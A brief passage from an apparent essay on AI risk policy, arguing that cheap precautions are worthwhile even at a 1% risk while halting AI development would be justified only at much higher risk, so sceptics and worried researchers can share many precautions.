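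This is true of any measure that is worth taking even at a 1% risk, like the cheap measures in the example, but not of the halt, which would be well worth it at 25% but not at 1%. A sceptic and a worried researcher could therefore support many of the same inexpensive precautions while still disagreeing about whether to stop building the systems.
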